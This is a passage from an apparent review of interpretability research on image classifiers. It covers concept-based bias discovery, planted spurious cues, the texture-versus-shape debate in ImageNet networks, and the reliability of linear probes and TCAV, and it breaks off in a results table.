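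They split the internal representations of CLIP, the model that matches pictures to text, into concepts with a sparse autoencoder. For each class, they then separate the concepts that help to identify it from those that merely accompany it. To do this, they cover the region of an image that shows the concept, or cover everything else, and measure how well CLIP still matches the image to the class name:

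```
necessity   = match of whole image / match without the concept
sufficiency = match of the concept alone / match of whole image
alignment   = (necessity + sufficiency) / 2
```

They average the first two over all images of the class. Suppose photographs of sea turtles have a match of 0.30, which falls to 0.20 without the shell and is 0.27 for the shell alone. The shell's alignment is the average of 0.30/0.20 and 0.27/0.30, which is 1.2. If the match is 0.29 without the beach and 0.18 for the beach alone, the beach's alignment is about 0.8. Concepts whose alignment is well above the class average, like the shell, count as targets, and the rest count as context. A context concept counts as a bias concept if its average strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for context concepts.

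In ImageNet, about 75% of the photographs of leatherback sea turtles show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater. Choi and Lim also found that pictures of necklaces often include mannequins, that the class "bridegroom" is associated with East Asian cultural settings, and that photographs of ice rinks in SUN397, a collection of scenes, often come from New York. None of these biases had labels, so finding them is a more realistic demonstration of discovery than recovering the background in Waterbirds.

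On datasets with known biases, Choi and Lim used ConceptScope to retrieve the ten test images most strongly linked to each spurious attribute. All ten were correct on Waterbirds and CelebA, but two earlier methods did equally well. On NICO++, a harder dataset, 73% to 74% of the images ConceptScope retrieved were correct, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method.

However, a bias in the photographs may not become a bias in the network. To connect the two, Choi and Lim sorted ImageNet's validation images by the strength of their target and bias concepts and tested 34 trained classifiers. Accuracy was generally highest when both kinds of concept were strong, lower when only the target was strong, and lowest when both were weak. This suggests that many classifiers benefit from the usual surroundings, although a turtle in an unusual place may also be harder to see. Finding out whether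 a particular classifier relies on those surroundings would still require testing it.

ConceptScope also depends on what CLIP has learned. If CLIP associates beaches with sea turtles, a beach alone will match "sea turtle" quite well, and the method could mistake the beach for a target. ConceptScope is also unlikely to find cues that CLIP doesn't represent clearly, such as the traces of resizing that reveal which collection a photograph came from.

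### Planted cues and users who didn't know about them

Researchers who report finding a bias usually know which one to expect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the case where the user doesn't know. They planted one of three signals in a single class of training images: a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. The images were hand X-rays for estimating age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds.

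To confirm that a network relied on a signal, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They classified a network as spurious if this switched more than 85% of the images to the planted class, and as normal if every signal switched fewer than 10%. They therefore knew the correct explanation before testing any method.

They tested heat maps, a concept-based method called TCAV, and a method that ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. TCAV fits a concept direction to example images supplied by the user and measures how sensitive a class score is to that direction.

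For networks that relied on the hospital tag in hand X-rays, the similarity between the heat maps and the correct explanation was 0.65 to 0.81, on a scale where 1 means identical. But the heat maps of normal networks, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a user could easily have concluded that those networks were biased when they weren't. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21, even in networks that relied on the blur.

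When Adebayo and colleagues tested for each signal, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, such as parts of the wrist and fingers, the results for spurious and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable, so a user who didn't think to test for the tag would have found nothing wrong.

Automatic concept discovery should help here, because the user doesn't have to propose the concept. Adebayo and colleagues examined the first stage of one such method, ACE, which cuts images into segments and groups them. That stage isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and failed with the stripes and the blur. CRAFT uses regular patches instead of segments, so it may do better with tags. A blur that covers the whole background would be harder to reveal with any of these methods, since a person looking at the patches might not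 recognise the blur as what they share.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some participants, but not others, that the network might rely on spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
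|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, every kind of explanation lowered the spurious network's rating from 4 to 3, so participants were somewhat more doubtful but didn't reject it. Only those who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. The ratings look fairly noisy, since warned participants without an explanation rated the normal network lower than the spurious one. Only about a quarter of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, so experts might do better. Even so, the results are a serious problem for the claim that explanations reveal unsuspected biases, because the signals were simple and the networks depended on them almost completely.

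### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations do contain evidence of unknown cues, even if people miss it. They replaced the human user with a classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each type, then tested whether it could tell from a single explanation if one of the remaining networks was spurious. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

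In one of the two datasets, the classifier could use heat maps to identify spurious networks at least 98% of the time, even when the images belonged to an unaffected class and didn't contain the signal. In the other dataset, it identified them from such images 59% to 69% of the time. Concept-based explanations were the least informative overall, probably because they reduce a network's responses to a few numbers. With these explanations, the classifier identified spurious networks 57% to 74% of the time across all images.

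The result means a bias can leave traces throughout a network. However, the classifier had been trained on explanations from 70 networks with the same bias, so the cue was unknown only in that nobody had described it in words. An engineer with one network and no biased examples to compare it with has a much harder task. Cardozo and colleagues accept that people often can't see this information and call for new methods to extract it.

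People may also overlook a cue that an explanation shows plainly. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 participants a simulated AI's decisions about whether people near railway tracks were in danger. Each decision came with five other images that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five had the same background as the original, the AI was presumably using the background, which had nothing to do with the danger. An instruction video had warned participants that the images could be too similar and that this might make the AI less reliable.

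Participants rated the AI at 55.0 on a scale from 0 to 100 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that was not statistically significant. Forty participants showed no clear preference, 14 preferred the same background and five preferred variation. When the images differed in how far people stood from the tracks, which does matter for danger, participants even gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have ignored the background because they judged it irrelevant to danger, instead of asking whether the AI used it.

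This affects the last step of CRAFT and of Vitry and colleagues' method, where a person judges from the patches whether the concept is legitimate. That judgement is easier with patches that show only bamboo than with complete scenes. Earlier studies, which mostly used features that are easy to isolate, did find that concept images helped people notice biases. The participants in the railway study were also novices, and the AI was not real.

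### Wires and coloured patches in medical images

Medical images are a hard test because only a specialist can judge whether many of their features are relevant. Adebayo and colleagues mention a convolutional network that was meant to detect hip fractures but relied on the type of X-ray scanner. The scanner affects the whole image, so there may be no particular patch that reveals it.

Recent studies have had more success with visible objects, though they used models that combine images and language instead of examining convolutional filters. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that classified chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the concepts it used most was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. Such wires and leads show that a doctor already suspected an illness, so a model that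 relies on them may miss the same illness in a patient no doctor has examined yet.

*S²COPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) trains a vision-language model to propose concepts without class or concept labels. The model writes several descriptions of an image, CLIP scores how well each one distinguishes that image from others, and training favours the descriptions with higher scores. Although the model was trained only on nature photographs, its descriptions of skin lesions mentioned the coloured calibration patches that doctors sometimes place next to a lesion. In this collection of lesion images, the patches appear with benign lesions, so a classifier can learn to treat them as a sign of a harmless lesion.

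The method flagged 83.4% of the training images with patches, and 95.5% of the images it flagged contained a patch. Xiang and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained a simple classifier on the rest. The error rate that the patches caused on malignant lesions fell from 74.9% to 59.9%. This is a useful improvement, but the classifier would still be dangerous in a clinic. About a sixth of the images with patches remained in the training set, which may have been enough for the classifier to learn the same association again.

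## Texture or shape: what ImageNet networks rely on

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) argued in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that networks trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture, such as fur or skin, while people go by shape. Such a bias would affect nearly every class, whereas cues such as the grass behind sheep or the coloured patches beside a skin lesion affect only a few classes each. It would also undermine the account of edges, parts and objects, because a network could contain filters for parts and still choose its labels by texture.

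### A cat with elephant skin

Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* reports that noise quickly distorts an image's local structure but leaves the object's shape more or less intact. Networks that fail on noisy images may therefore depend on local structure.

To test this, Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another. A ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a cat as a tabby with 71.1% probability, and a close-up of elephant skin as an Indian elephant with 81.4%. When they repainted the cat photograph with the texture of the elephant skin, the network's top answer was "Indian elephant", with 63.9%, and none of its top three answers was a kind of cat.

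They made 1,280 such images from 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, in 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. All four networks in the test recognised every object and every texture when they saw it alone. Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

```
shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)
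```

| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

InceptionV1 is the network whose car detector combines windows and wheels, so a well-organised circuit for parts can coexist with a preference for texture.

The shape-bias score counts only the answers that match an image's shape or texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the test with their own ResNet-50, which classified 11.7% of the images by shape and 48.4% by texture. Its shape bias is therefore 11.7/60.1 = 19.5%, which excludes the 40% of its answers that matched neither cue.

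The human figure is also hard to interpret. When Geirhos and colleagues told other participants to ignore the shape and choose the texture, they still mostly chose the shape. Hermann and colleagues calculated from these data that people named the correct texture only 14.2% of the time, while guessing would give 6.25%. Either people can't ignore shape, or they couldn't recognise many of the textures, in which case that failure explains part of the gap between people and networks.

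### How training changes the preference

Geirhos and colleagues then redrew each ImageNet image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on this Stylized-ImageNet had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% when trained on the original images.

They also tested BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that see an image only as a collection of small patches. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the full network. On Stylized-ImageNet, the figures were 10.0% and 79.0%. A network can therefore classify many ImageNet pictures using tiny patterns alone, so it has little need to learn whole shapes.

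Hermann and colleagues looked for the parts of ordinary training that affect shape bias, and found that cropping is one. The standard procedure shows the network random pieces of each photograph, sometimes only 8% of its area, and a small piece often lacks the object's outline. Using the centre of each photograph instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Combining larger crops, distorted colours, blur, noise and longer training raised it to 62.2%, although ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

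Convolution itself seems to matter little to whether a network prefers texture over shape. A network that used attention instead, the operation used in transformers, had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for a similar convolutional network. Hermann and colleagues also trained networks on large letters made of small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones.

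### Shape and texture inside the layers

A network's labels for images with conflicting shape and texture show which cue it relies on, but not what its filters encode. Hermann and colleagues trained linear probes on the responses of ImageNet networks to the repainted images. Using AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the probes identified the correct shape 77.9% of the time and the correct texture 65.6%. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture. Shape was harder to identify from the layers after these, so the networks seem to discard some shape information just before classification.

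Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how much of each layer encodes the two cues. They took photographs of single objects and repainted each one in five textures. Two versions of the same photograph share a shape, while two different photographs in the same texture share only the texture. If a filter encodes shape, its responses to the two images of a same-shape pair should rise and fall together over many pairs. The correlation ρ between the responses sets a minimum for the information they share, provided that each follows a bell curve:

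```
shared information ≥ −½ log(1 − ρ²)
```

This minimum is zero when ρ is 0 and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. To score a whole layer, Islam and colleagues added up its filters' correlations, once for shape and once for texture. They then used a softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to 100%, to divide the layer between shape, texture and a remainder with a fixed score. The table shows the shares for the five stages of ResNet-50.

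| Stage | Shape, ImageNet | Texture, ImageNet | Shape, Stylized-ImageNet | Texture, Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 42.2% | 12.5% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 14.1% | 40.2% | 14.1% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 14.6% | 39.5% | 14.8% | 39.5% |
| 4 | 15.3% | 37.9% | 17.7% | 34.7% |
| 5 | 17.0% | 33.8% | 26.2% | 23.3% |

The share for shape grows relative to texture with depth, but after ordinary training, the share for texture is still twice as large in the last stage. Training on stylized images changes almost nothing before stage 4. In AlexNet, the share for shape peaks at the end of the convolutional layers and then falls, which agrees with what Hermann and colleagues could read from that network. During training, the last stage of ResNet-50 moved steadily from texture towards shape.

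The trends are more trustworthy than the percentages. A softmax never gives a share of zero, so shape would receive a share of stage 1 even if no filter there encoded it. Two versions of the same photograph also have the same background layout, so the method may count some of that layout as shape. Islam and colleagues compared their texture estimates with the number of texture, material and colour detectors that Network Dissection finds. Both methods mostly gave higher numbers for networks with smaller receptive fields, but the values themselves differed considerably.

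Their other test measures how well the frozen responses reveal an object's outline. They trained a small read-out of up to three convolutional layers to mark which pixels belong to any object, and another to label each pixel with the object's class. The scores are average overlaps with the correct regions. With three layers on the last stage of ResNet-50, the read-outs scored 79.8% for outlines and 61.6% for classes. Training the whole network for the task gave 82.2% and 68.1%. One-layer read-outs on stage 3 scored 59.6% for outlines but only 10.9% for classes, so the network separates objects from their surroundings well before the stage where it can identify them. The outline score also rose early in training, reaching 97% of its final value after 10 of the 90 passes through ImageNet.

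A three-layer read-out on an untrained ResNet-50 scored 58.0% on outlines, so the outline scores are less impressive than they look. The ImageNet network's outline score fell to 45.7% on repainted photographs, about what stage 1 alone scored on ordinary photographs. This suggests that the network finds outlines partly by detecting boundaries between textures. The images' unfamiliar look may account for some of the drop, but the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet still scored 60.3%.

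Islam and colleagues also removed filters, but they measured the effect on the read-outs rather than on the network's own labels. Removing the 300 filters most related to shape lowered the one-layer outline score from 70.6% to 61.6%. The score fell to 66.3% when they removed 300 texture filters, and to 62.9% when they removed 300 filters related mainly to neither. The "shape" filters were therefore hardly more important for outlines than filters that supposedly encode neither shape nor texture.

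### Strong responses carry structure

A single feature map can contain both shape and texture cues. In *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) separated the strongest responses in each map of VGG-16 from the rest, then adjusted synthetic images to reproduce one group or the other. Images that matched the strong responses showed the scene's large structures with little detail, while those that matched the weaker responses showed mostly local texture. This may explain why looser thresholds in Network Dissection shifted the names of filters towards colours and textures.

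Li and colleagues also took trained AlexNet and VGG-16 networks, kept only the strongest 10% or 20% of responses in each map of a layer, and set the rest to zero. Without retraining, this raised the networks' shape bias to at least the level of the best vision transformers in their comparison. They then trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes with a 20% limit in one layer. The limit raised its accuracy on repainted test images from 49.3% to 55.4%, and on ordinary ones from 87.8% to 89.4%.

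Another version replaced all the responses kept in a map with their average, so that they differed only in position. Accuracy was 56.8% on repainted images but fell to 84.9% on ordinary images. The positions of strong responses therefore seem to carry much of the information about shape.

The effect on the conflict images may have a more mundane explanation. Texture covers the whole repainted image, including the background, so keeping only a tenth of the positions removes most of the places where a network could detect it. Because shape bias is a ratio, it rises if the network recognises fewer textures, even if it recognises no more shapes.

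### Why a prominent feature may matter little

Islam and colleagues' estimates don't imply that an ImageNet network relies on texture twice as much as on shape. Experiments in which researchers control every feature of the data show why.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made images of simple objects, each with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained networks to classify the images by one of these features, then tested whether the other features could be read from the late layers. Even before training, all three features could be read well above chance, and colour could be read perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Training on one feature made the others harder to read but did not remove them. A feature can therefore be readable because random filters pass it on, even if the network does not use it.

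They also tested what happens when two features predict the label equally well. The networks relied on colour more than shape, and on shape more than texture. This order matches how easily each feature could be read from the networks before training. Sometimes the feature a network relied on less became harder to read than in an untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues found the reverse order for shape and texture, and this difference is further evidence that the images matter more than the architecture.

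The features a network uses can account for very different shares of the variance in a layer's responses. Suppose a layer has two filters. The first outputs 3 or −3 depending on an object's colour, and the second outputs 1 or −1 depending on its shape. If both values of each feature are equally common, colour accounts for 9/(9 + 1) = 90% of the variance. But the next layer can multiply the shape filter's output by 3, so the network can use both features equally well.

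*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) found such imbalances in trained networks. In the simplest experiment, a small non-convolutional network received 32 numbers, each 0 or 1, and was trained to output two features of them. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four others was odd. The network computed both perfectly on new inputs, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variance in the second-to-last layer, and a plot of that layer's two main directions showed only the easy feature.

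This is partly because networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but didn't close. A hard feature can also take more forms because a network can compute it from different intermediate steps. When the researchers counted every pattern of the four inputs as part of the hard feature, and also trained the network on it first, the gap disappeared.

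They found similar imbalances in several architectures, although some combinations of network and task could reverse them. *Representation biases* (2025) notes that other researchers have seen similar effects in larger models trained on more natural data. The variance that texture explains in a layer of ResNet-50 may therefore reflect how easy texture is to compute, or how early the network learned it. Researchers have to remove texture to find out how much the network depends on it.

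### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, did this for shape, texture and colour. They mainly object that the conflict test measures preference, not reliance. Suppose a network gives a category 2 points if its texture is present and 1 point if its shape is. On a cat repainted with elephant texture, elephant beats cat by 2 to 1, so the network's shape bias is 0%. But if an ordinary cat loses its texture, cat still wins by 1 to 0, so the network can recognise the cat without its texture.

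Burgert and colleagues also object to the images. Many "textures" contain colours and recognisable small shapes, such as the clock faces covering an aeroplane. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so a network gets more evidence for the texture than for the shape. A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues supports this objection. When they filled an object's silhouette with a texture and left the background white, the networks preferred texture less strongly, though the images were also harder to interpret.

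The last objection is that the icons people clicked on showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape. This could explain a few of their answers, but probably not a shape bias of 95.9%.

For their own test, Burgert and colleagues used 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into squares and shuffling them. A 3 by 3 grid, with squares about 75 pixels wide, breaks up the object but leaves many of its parts intact. A 6 by 6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, breaks up the parts too. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from a list of words instead of icons. The table shows the percentage of their original accuracy that the networks and the people kept.

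| | Whole shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
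| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. When they tested a ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet, it relied more on local shape than on texture for 88% of the classes. Exceptions included corn, zebras and stone walls. On average, the network kept 24% of its accuracy after local shuffling and 62% after smoothing. Smoothing reduced accuracy more than it had with the 16 broad categories, presumably because similar classes, such as dog breeds, often differ in their coats.

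The shuffling result is strong evidence against the simplest version of the texture account. If ResNet-50 only registered which small patterns occur somewhere in a picture, moving them around would have little effect on its accuracy. Shuffling also creates artificial edges where the squares meet, so Burgert and colleagues drew the same edges onto unshuffled photographs. On an 8 by 8 grid, the edges alone lowered the basic ResNet-50's accuracy considerably, to 54.0%, but shuffling the squares lowered it to 6.9%.

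The ranking of local shape above texture is less secure, because the two changes differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that shuffling on a 6 by 6 grid left 18% of the edge structure, while smoothing left 52% of the texture. A stronger blur removed more texture but also more of the shape. They did not include a control that matches the size of the disturbances, as Kousar and Zia did for blocks of layers. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces each cue without eliminating it.

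The two ResNet-50s have the same architecture, so the difference between them shows that training has a large effect. Part of that difference may come from CutMix, a training method that pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and so gets a network used to misplaced pieces. All three convolutional networks that kept more than 60% of their accuracy after local shuffling were trained with CutMix, while four of the five that kept less were not. So the modern ResNet-50 may have learned to cope with shuffled squares without becoming much less dependent on local shape in ordinary photographs.

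### Everyday, medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and satellite or aerial images. The datasets have different numbers of classes, so they corrected for guessing:

```
relative accuracy = (accuracy after the change − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)
```

With ten equally likely classes, for example, a fall from 80% to 45% gives (45 − 10)/(80 − 10) = 0.5.

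Networks for everyday photographs depended most on local shape and lost little accuracy when texture or colour was removed. Medical networks depended much more on colour, except those for chest X-rays, which are grey. Networks for images of blood cells and tissue samples also depended moderately on texture. Networks for satellite and aerial images were the most sensitive to texture and also needed colour. This makes sense because classes such as farmland or housing have no characteristic outline. Smoothing the images to remove texture may also erase houses and cars only a few pixels wide, so some of the apparent reliance on texture may be reliance on small objects.

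Biases learned from ImageNet partly carried over to the satellite networks. Those that started from ImageNet weights lost up to 20% less accuracy when texture or colour was reduced, and up to 7% more when shape was disrupted.

### Facts and definitions

Much of the conflict between the two titles is a matter of wording. Burgert and colleagues reject the idea that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture, but Geirhos and colleagues had already written that the bias is "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". Nobody in this debate denies that ordinary ImageNet networks usually choose the elephant's texture over the cat's shape, or that different training changes the choice.

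The studies also define the cues differently. Geirhos and colleagues count any region with uniform statistics as texture, so a picture of many bottles side by side is a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues count the outline of each bottle as local shape. Islam and colleagues use "shape" only for an object's silhouette, which leaves out a cat's eyes and mouth.

The later data are compatible with the 2018 claim that texture matters more than global shape. The basic ResNet-50 kept 79.5% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues reduced texture and 83.2% when they broke up the whole object, so it depended slightly more on texture, although the smoothing had removed only about half of it. People depended slightly more on global shape. The 2018 claim looks largely right for this network if eyes, wheels and clock faces count as texture, but mostly wrong if they count as shape.

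Other disagreements are factual, and experiments could settle them. One is how much accuracy a network loses when shape and texture are changed equally strongly. Another is whether ResNet-50 would still classify mostly by texture in a fairer conflict test, one that used only textures without small objects, such as fur and skin, and applied them only to the animal's body. If it still labeled most cats with elephant skin "elephant", clock faces in the textures and texture in the background could no longer explain the bias.

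## Testing the tools: linear probes and synthetic images

Many claims about what a layer encodes depend on linear probes or synthetic images. For example, Hermann and colleagues used probes to find shape information in networks that mostly choose labels by texture, and Olah's team used synthetic images to help name the filters of InceptionV1. Both tools can mislead, because a probe may detect something that is only correlated with the concept, and a synthetic image may activate a filter in a way that photographs never do.

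### What a linear probe measures

To probe a layer, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, take the list h of its responses to each image and train a separate classifier on it:

```
class probabilities = softmax(W h + b)
```

Training adjusts only the probe's weights W and constants b, so the probe can't influence the network. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once. They attached probes throughout a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and measured how often each probe misclassified an image, with 1,000 possible classes. To keep the probes small, they averaged each feature map into a single number.

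| Position of the probe | Numbers it receives | Error, first to last block |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 99% |
| Stage 1 | 256 | 94% to 88% |
| Stage 2 | 512 | 87% to 76% |
| Stage 3 | 1,024 | 77% to 51% |
| Stage 4 | 2,048 | 41% to 31% |

The probes improve steadily with depth even though a later layer can't contain information about the image that the earlier layers lacked. Alain and Bengio explain that a probe measures how usable the information is, not how much of it there is. For example, a photograph of a lion would help someone standing near it, but the photograph's raw computer code would not, although both contain the same information.

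Suppose two filters, A and B, each output 0 or 1, and a concept is present when exactly one of them outputs 1. A linear probe on these outputs fails because no weighted sum can separate (1, 0) and (0, 1) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the next layer computes ReLU(A − B) and ReLU(B − A), their sum is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe there succeeds. A probe's failure therefore doesn't show that a layer lacks the concept.

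A probe's success also needs careful interpretation. Later probes do better partly because they receive many more numbers than the probe on the input image, which receives only the average red, green and blue. This can't explain all of the improvement, since the error also falls within each stage, where the number of inputs stays the same. In a small network for handwritten digits, the error fell from 8% to 2% across untrained layers. Hermann and Lampinen likewise found features that probes could read before the network was trained.

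### From a probe to a concept direction

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned the probe into a way of testing whether a network uses a concept. Their method, TCAV, is the one that missed unsuspected cues in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. A user collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to separate the layer's responses to the two sets, and the direction at right angles to its boundary becomes the "concept activation vector", v. The sensitivity of class k to the concept in one image is

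```
S = (gradient of the score for class k) · v
```

Here v has length 1. If the gradient is (2, −1, 0) and v is (0.6, 0, 0.8), S is 1.2, so a step of 0.1 in the direction of the concept raises the score by about 0.12. The TCAV score summarises a whole class:

```
TCAV score = images of the class with S > 0 / all images of the class
```

If S is positive for stripes in 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9. The score depends only on the sign of S, so a concept that barely affects the network's output for each photograph can score as high as one that determines the label.

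Even a random set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and discard the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This precaution matters most near the output, where the gradient can point the same way for every image, so that even a meaningless direction scores either 0 or 1. Over many runs, such directions should score 0 about as often as 1, which averages to about 0.5, so the test rejects them.

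In InceptionV1 and a later version of it, the method linked red to fire engines, stripes to zebras and the concept "female" to aprons. With just 30 pictures of each concept from an image search, it also showed that arms mattered more to "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested did. This is consistent with the work of Ghorbani and Zou, who used a different method and found a filter for people with bare arms.

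Kim and colleagues also tested the method on networks where they roughly knew which cue mattered more. They wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on versions in which different proportions of the captions were wrong. A network that stayed accurate on photographs without captions must have relied on the picture. For cabs, all the networks relied mainly on the picture, and the TCAV scores agreed. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture as the captions became less reliable, and the scores rose accordingly. Fifty people who saw heat maps instead of TCAV scores identified the more important cue only 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

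This is good evidence that the method can work, but captions are an easy case. To define the caption concept, Kim and colleagues shuffled all the pixels outside the caption, so the probe had little else to learn from. Photographs of horses or cars usually include scenery, which a probe could learn from instead.

### Probes that never saw the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how much this scenery matters. They took 148 kinds of object from Broden, the labelled image set used in Network Dissection, and probed the first block of ResNet-50's last stage. For each object, they trained a standard probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.

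They then ran the probe on more images without the object and collected 50 that the probe wrongly classified as containing the object. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without the object. The second probe for "horse" therefore trained without any images labelled as containing a horse.

On new images, half of which contained the object, the standard probes averaged 81% accuracy and the second probes averaged 74%. The two directions for the same object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, while the standard directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room, had a cosine similarity of 0.44. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a probe has found the concept it is named after.

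The cosine is harder to interpret than the accuracy. The first probe selects the images for the second, so the two directions will resemble each other to some extent. The false positives for "horse" may also include both empty pastures and cows, which have legs and coats like a horse's. The experiment alone can't show how much of the overlap comes from backgrounds and how much from similar body features.

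Other evidence suggests that backgrounds play a large part. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues made synthetic images for the standard "car" direction, and these appeared to contain vegetation and stretches of road. They then removed the part that the direction shared with the second probe:

```
corrected direction = v1 − (v1 · v2) v2
```

Here v1 is the standard direction and v2 is the direction from false positives. The vegetation and road were much less prominent in the images for the corrected direction. For "building", the probes often gave weight to the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because sky there indicates an outdoor scene.

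The probes go wrong partly because they have too many weights for the number of training images. This block of ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 maps of 7 by 7 positions, or about 100,000 numbers, while each probe trained on 100 images. All 148 objects were perfectly separable in training, but with so few images, many directions separate the images equally well. Nothing in the training favours the direction that represents the object over one that represents its usual surroundings.

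### How the probing images enter the result

A probe adds a second dataset, with its own biases, to the analysis. The simplest kind of concept direction is the difference between a layer's average responses to two sets of pictures. Suppose a layer has one response for horses and one for grass, and the averages are (1, 0.9) for photographs of horses and (0, 0.2) for random photographs. The difference is (1, 0.7), or about (0.82, 0.57) when scaled to length 1.

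Suppose the network's score for "lawn mower" depends only on grass, so that its gradient is (0, 1). Its sensitivity to the "horse" direction is then 0.57 in every image, which gives a TCAV score of 1. Repeating the test with new random photographs doesn't help, because they also contain little grass. The user would wrongly conclude that the network associates lawn mowers with horses, because the user's pictures of horses contain grass.

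The false sensitivity disappears if the user compares horses with cows on grass, whose average is (0, 0.9), because the difference is then (1, 0). Kim and colleagues offer a version of TCAV that compares related concepts with each other, such as stripes with dots and zigzags, and used it in many of their experiments. This version removes only what the compared sets have in common, so the user still has to guess which surroundings might produce a false sensitivity.

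Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues compared several changes to the probe. One gives each filter a single weight instead of one for every position, which reduces the number of weights from about 100,000 to 2,048. Another uses the object outlines in Broden to train the weighted sum of responses to be high inside the object and low outside it. A third averages this outline-based direction with the standard one.

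To measure reliance on scenery, they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random pictures that didn't contain the object. They also calculated what share of the positive evidence for the object came from the region the object covered. The table shows averages, in per cent, from a separate set of runs.

| Probe | Accuracy | Accuracy with new backgrounds | Evidence from the object |
|---|---|---|---|
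| Standard | 82.9 | 55.1 | 16.1 |
| Standard, one weight per filter | 84.8 | 57.1 | 18.6 |
| Difference of averages, one weight per filter | 82.3 | 53.9 | 15.5 |
| Outlines | 63.3 | 59.0 | 23.1 |
| Outlines, one weight per filter | 72.8 | 60.7 | 22.5 |
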